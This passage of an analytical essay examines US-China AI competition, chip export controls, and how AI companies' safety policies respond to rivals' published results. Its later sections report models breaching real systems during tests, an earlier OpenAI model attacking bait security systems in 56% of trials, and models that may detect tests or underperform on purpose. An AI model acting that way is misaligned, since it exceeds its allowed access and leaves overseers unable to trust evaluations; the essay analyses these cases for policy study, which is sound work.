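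The letter is good evidence that an evaluation reached a legislator, but Khanna is in the opposition, and he mainly used it to argue for more evaluations. He complained that CAISI had lost one head after four days and another after three months. He also asked Lutnick to explain reports that officials had stopped CAISI from publishing some assessments. If those reports are true, the published record may leave out results the administration disliked. If the administration had relied heavily on CAISI's findings, it would also have had good reason to keep CAISI better staffed.

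Lutnick's September 2025 statement cited an evaluation as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, but it was a press comment and changed no rules. The distillation warning gave specific advice, but its main evidence was about accounts, proxies and requests.

### Chip exports

Chip controls are the American policy most likely to slow Chinese AI. The United States introduced the first broad controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI started the chatbot race by releasing ChatGPT.

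The US tightened and then loosened its limits on chip sales to China in the year after R1. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. R1 might explain the tightening in April, but it can't also explain the two later decisions to loosen. About ten weeks before the H200 decision, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek was well behind American models, which might have made the sale seem safer. In his announcement, however, Trump talked about jobs and taxpayers, and stressed that Nvidia's newest chips were not included.

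By late November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules again, this time on data centres in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* links the change to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a company called Megaspeed. China was further behind by then than in July. The best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 65, although a recent change to the index accounted for a little of the gap. If Washington tightened controls because the American lead was shrinking, it would more likely have done so in July.

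Policy also affects the measurements. The same article cites a report that Z.ai has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. If the lag grows over the next year, export controls will have caused part of it, but some observers may conclude that China was never a serious competitor.

### One gap, four policies

Americans have used both a large lead and a small one to defend opposite policies.

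| Belief about the lead | Policy | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Sell China older chips | America keeps the best ones, and Chinese developers stay dependent on its technology |
| Large | Slow down | There is time to spend on safety |
| Small | Tighten chip controls | Computing power is the advantage China can least easily match |
| Small | Speed up | Every month counts |

Lutnick made the first argument in July 2025, when he defended the H20 sales by saying that China would get only America's fourth-best chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes the second. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%. A 2% reduction would still leave it at 9.8 to 1. That is a strong reply to people who oppose modest rules because of China, but it doesn't cover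 a deliberate slowdown, which would reduce the advantage much more.

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and said that how far the United States could slow down depended on the size of its lead. As a rough calculation, suppose both countries normally advance at the same speed, and the United States slows to half speed while China does not. China would then catch up in twice the length of the lead, which is 16 months if the lead is eight months and eight months if it is four. The published estimates of the lead therefore imply that the United States could develop at half speed for anywhere from a few weeks to two years before China caught up.

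The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If the three agencies are right that distillation is at the core of Chinese companies' strategy, slower American progress would give those companies less to copy, and they would slow down too. Officials use the distillation charge to argue for sanctions, but it is also an argument that pacing is safer than it looks. That argument would be much weaker if Chinese laboratories could replace distillation with their own research once they got close to the American frontier.

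Amodei also wants to protect the lead that pacing would use up. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. That May, a policy paper from his company argued for stricter chip controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports the paper's estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Controls would lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. They also benefit Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that the May paper assumes the next two years will decide the contest. If they don't, a temporary lead in chips is worth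 much less.

Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He called warnings of human extinction a hoax and said on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to The Business Times. He and Amodei agreed that the United States was ahead, but they disagreed about how dangerous AI is and whether the country should preserve its lead or use it to slow down. A more accurate index would not have settled that dispute. This supports Qian's argument that indices do not drive decisions, though a measurement can still make some arguments less believable. After K3, for instance, it became harder to argue that the United States could slow down for a year without China catching up.

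### The Chinese reading of American motives

Chinese commentators think Washington objects to Chinese success itself. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that Bessent's threat reflected anxiety about China's advances and a "technological hegemony mindset". Beijing Cultural Review, a Chinese journal, translated the CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI. An editor's note warned readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that the "threats" in it ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China.

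These outlets have their own loyalties, but the American texts give their claims some support. The September warning says distillation threatens "U.S. technological leadership", and the acting director of the cybersecurity agency spoke of campaigns that could close the gap with American companies. Both statements are about the United States losing its lead, rather than about the models being dangerous. American developers also face commercial competition. The Business Times reports that in July 2026 Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens American companies used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, up from 1.2% in December 2024.

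The Chinese interpretation leaves out the evidence of real danger. The British institute, which has no American lead to defend, also found that K3 would attempt cyberattacks without refusing. Chen Yixin's article showed that security officials in Beijing have similar fears about American models. A country could also fairly complain that a rival had stolen access to its products, even if it wanted to stay ahead.

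The comparison that most favours the Chinese view concerns open-weight models. CAISI notes that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. This is equally true of American open-weight models, yet the AI Action Plan encourages American companies to release them.

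## How AI companies respond to rivals' published results

If published results change anyone's behaviour, they should change that of AI companies, whose managers watch competitors closely and can lose customers to a better model within a week. An AI company can also move a release date in days, while a government may need months to change an export rule. But the effect is hard to detect because the leading companies release something every few weeks, so almost any launch will come soon after a rival's strong result, whether or not the two are connected.

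### The "code red" of December 2025

Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it topped the industry's leaderboards. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in an internal memo, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. He told staff that OpenAI would delay work on advertising and AI agents to focus on improving ChatGPT. Sun (2025) relays a report in The Verge that OpenAI also moved up the planned release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th.

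A chief executive's memo, a change of priorities and a new release date all followed within weeks of the rival's launch, which is strong evidence of a reaction. But nobody can train a leading model in ten days, so GPT-5.2 must have been nearly finished already. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. She had reason to deny that OpenAI had rushed, but even if she was right, Google's launch could have changed the release date. An earlier release harms safety only if the company tests less to meet it, and the date alone doesn't show that.

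Altman seems to have worried more about losing users than about losing on benchmarks. He moved staff to work on ChatGPT, and he planned to end the code red in January after Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Google declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier because it feared for its search business. Both companies were reacting to a product that millions of people could try, so it is hard to say how they would have reacted to benchmark scores alone.

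### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May 2026, exactly a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Some press coverage treated the preview as a reply, including The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*.

The dates fit parallel development better than a response to Mythos. OpenAI released its first model with what it calls "High" cyber capability in February, two months before Mythos. In April, according to Neowin, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised version of an older model. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, far too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response.

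The Cyber version needed even less new work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI stressed that it was no smarter than the ordinary GPT-5.5, only less restricted. The ordinary model refuses requests for a working attack on a known flaw, while a middle tier for approved users supplies the code. In a demonstration, GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the attack on a test server and took control of it.

A company can lift restrictions for selected customers in a few weeks, so the timing and terms of access are the parts of the release most likely to have been a reaction. Anthropic had just drawn the attention of banks and governments to this kind of tool. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) presents the launch as part of years of work for cyber defenders. A company would write that whether or not it was reacting to a rival, but the dates support OpenAI's account, and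 there is no equivalent of Altman's memo to show that the launch was a reaction.

The two companies had also reached a similar level. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their results would still differ by at least one success about four times out of five. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on individual expert-level tasks. In June an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Companies with similar chips, methods and customers will often produce similar models within weeks of each other without relying on published scores.

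### A slowdown that no rival caused

OpenAI's largest change of pace in 2026 came from its own tests and its own accident. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

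In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it slowed development because of the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In November, the company was still holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

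OpenAI slowed down while its competitors were close and told them it was slowing down, which counts against the strongest version of the racing view. The competitors still mattered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that part of the urgency was to prepare for similar development elsewhere, though he was giving this as a reason to hurry safety work.

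It is unclear how Anthropic responded to the news about Astra. A week later, it published a risk report showing that it was not slowing development broadly. An AI analyst told Axios that if everyone else paced themselves and Anthropic did not, it would probably reach AGI first (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But the report covered events only up to 15 July, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, so it can't show what Anthropic decided after OpenAI's announcement.

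After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI's report may have prompted Anthropic to search for the same failure, though Anthropic might already have been looking.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Rivals' results have a more formal role in safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber security, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

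Under the full clause, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a system. It must also judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and say publicly that it is loosening them. Its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, and it must publish information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 40%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival. OpenAI could argue that stopping 80% would then be almost as safe as stopping 95%, and would annoy fewer legitimate users. Under the clause, it could not go below 40%. Two companies with the same rule therefore could not keep undercutting each other, as the teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the least careful company with a dangerous model would set the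 lower limit for everyone else.

The argument is strongest for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, and much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. A second AI that is prone to break out of its test environment adds to the danger from the first, no matter how badly the first company behaves.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of the clause (Fortune, 2025). The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without a required level of assurance, it is hard to check a promise to stay safer than a rival.

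There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It would have had to announce the change, and its statements on Astra describe tighter safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, up from 59% for the previous model. GPT-5.5-Cyber had fewer restrictions than the ordinary version, but OpenAI justified this on the grounds that it vetted the users, and the framework allows that regardless of what rivals do.

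Under a less noticed passage in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' dangerous models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes any public evidence of how those companies protect their models. A rival's system card could therefore affect an ordinary release decision without any announcement, and outsiders would probably never know. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these rules may not last.

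### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to by itself.

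Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

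No particular evaluation of a rival seems to have prompted the change. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because of what competitors might do, so this is evidence that rivalry weakens commitments, but poor evidence that published results do.

The concession also opens the decision to the objection that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. A company that drops the promise as competition grows has kept it only while it was easy to keep. Each company that does this gives the others another reason to follow. Six months later, OpenAI's slowdown showed that one company could stop some of its most important training without waiting for the rest. Anthropic could fairly reply that a two-week slowdown is a poor test of its argument, which is about falling far behind. By September its chief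 executive was calling for the industry to slow down together.

Version 3.0 retained some promises that depend on competitors. Except in the last row of the table, these promises concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
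| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would be no harder or costlier for Anthropic to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A rival's convincing safety report might oblige Anthropic to improve its own protections, while a rival's strong capability result might free it from the duty to delay by showing that it no longer had a significant lead. If Anthropic had decided in August 2026 that it had a highly capable model, OpenAI's announcement about Astra would have made it harder for Anthropic to maintain that it had such a lead.

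The table omits what may be the most likely case, a competitor that is close behind and has weak or unknown protections. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. Its promises in the first two rows apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it can go ahead if a rival publishes nothing. By contrast, OpenAI's safeguards don't change if a rival publishes nothing, because OpenAI then has nothing to confirm.

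Anthropic may also defend a risky decision by arguing that its models add little to the danger others already pose. Its risk report must then compare its capabilities and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. When the argument plays a major part, both the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It has little need for this argument as long as it judges the absolute risk to be low. The policy's terms may change again, since Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

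### Models that stay inside the company

A company that responds to its rivals' released models may overlook stronger ones that they use only internally. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff were using heavily for coding and for generating data. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell. Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for holding it back, including a worry that releasing it would help competitors advance.

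Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It has also promised to discuss an unreleased model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. A model can be useful for months before Anthropic makes that decision, and in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, a long enough delay of this kind makes it profitable to cheat on an understanding to slow down. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which leaves out many internal models.

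Even when a company describes its internal capabilities, outsiders may be unable to check what it says. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

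Much of the other evidence was private, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR explains in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. A competitor or a foreign government would have had only Anthropic's summary.

METR has since proposed a way to close part of this gap. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it asks developers to help it produce public evidence on what their internal incidents reveal about misalignment, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. Rivals would be especially interested in the last of these, because an honest answer might reassure or alarm them more than any benchmark.

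The proposal depends on companies agreeing to it. METR lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. It produced the other three, all on Chinese models, without any company involvement, so it could test only what the Chinese companies had released. If only American companies made wider use of METR's method, the Chinese government would learn more about American laboratories without the American government learning any more about Chinese ones.

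### Flattering and uncertain scores

Accurate published scores can also mislead. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Training on the public questions may explain the difference. A company that used only public tests to judge its lead over open-weight models would think that lead was about half as long as the private tests suggest.

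OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. But OpenAI's charts show results for the version with special access for security work, and ordinary customers get a more restricted one. A rival worried about losing customers would therefore need different figures from one worried about cyberattacks.

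Companies also choose the scale on which they measure their models. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates nevertheless put the model on the existing trend of the public Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic uses its own version of that index, probably with more internal tests. A day after publishing the card, it renamed its version so that readers would not confuse the two.

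Independent measurement doesn't remove the problem, particularly for the strongest models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, and Understanding AI reported that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show its limit. If task lengths double every four months, that range spans about 15 months of progress. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. It was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered improvements.

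### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. METR noticed growing awareness of testing when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

This could affect a capability score if a model deliberately did badly. OpenAI already treats any single measurement as a minimum, because the same model may do better with better tools or instructions. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable to this problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the bait in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but it is also more capable, and a more capable model might be better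 at spotting a trap.

Both companies' competitor rules require them to judge how safe a rival's models are, and the public evidence is often results like these. Anthropic could copy OpenAI's monitoring or its isolated test environments with some idea of what they would do. Anthropic would find it much harder to decide from a published score of zero whether Astra had set a standard it had to match.
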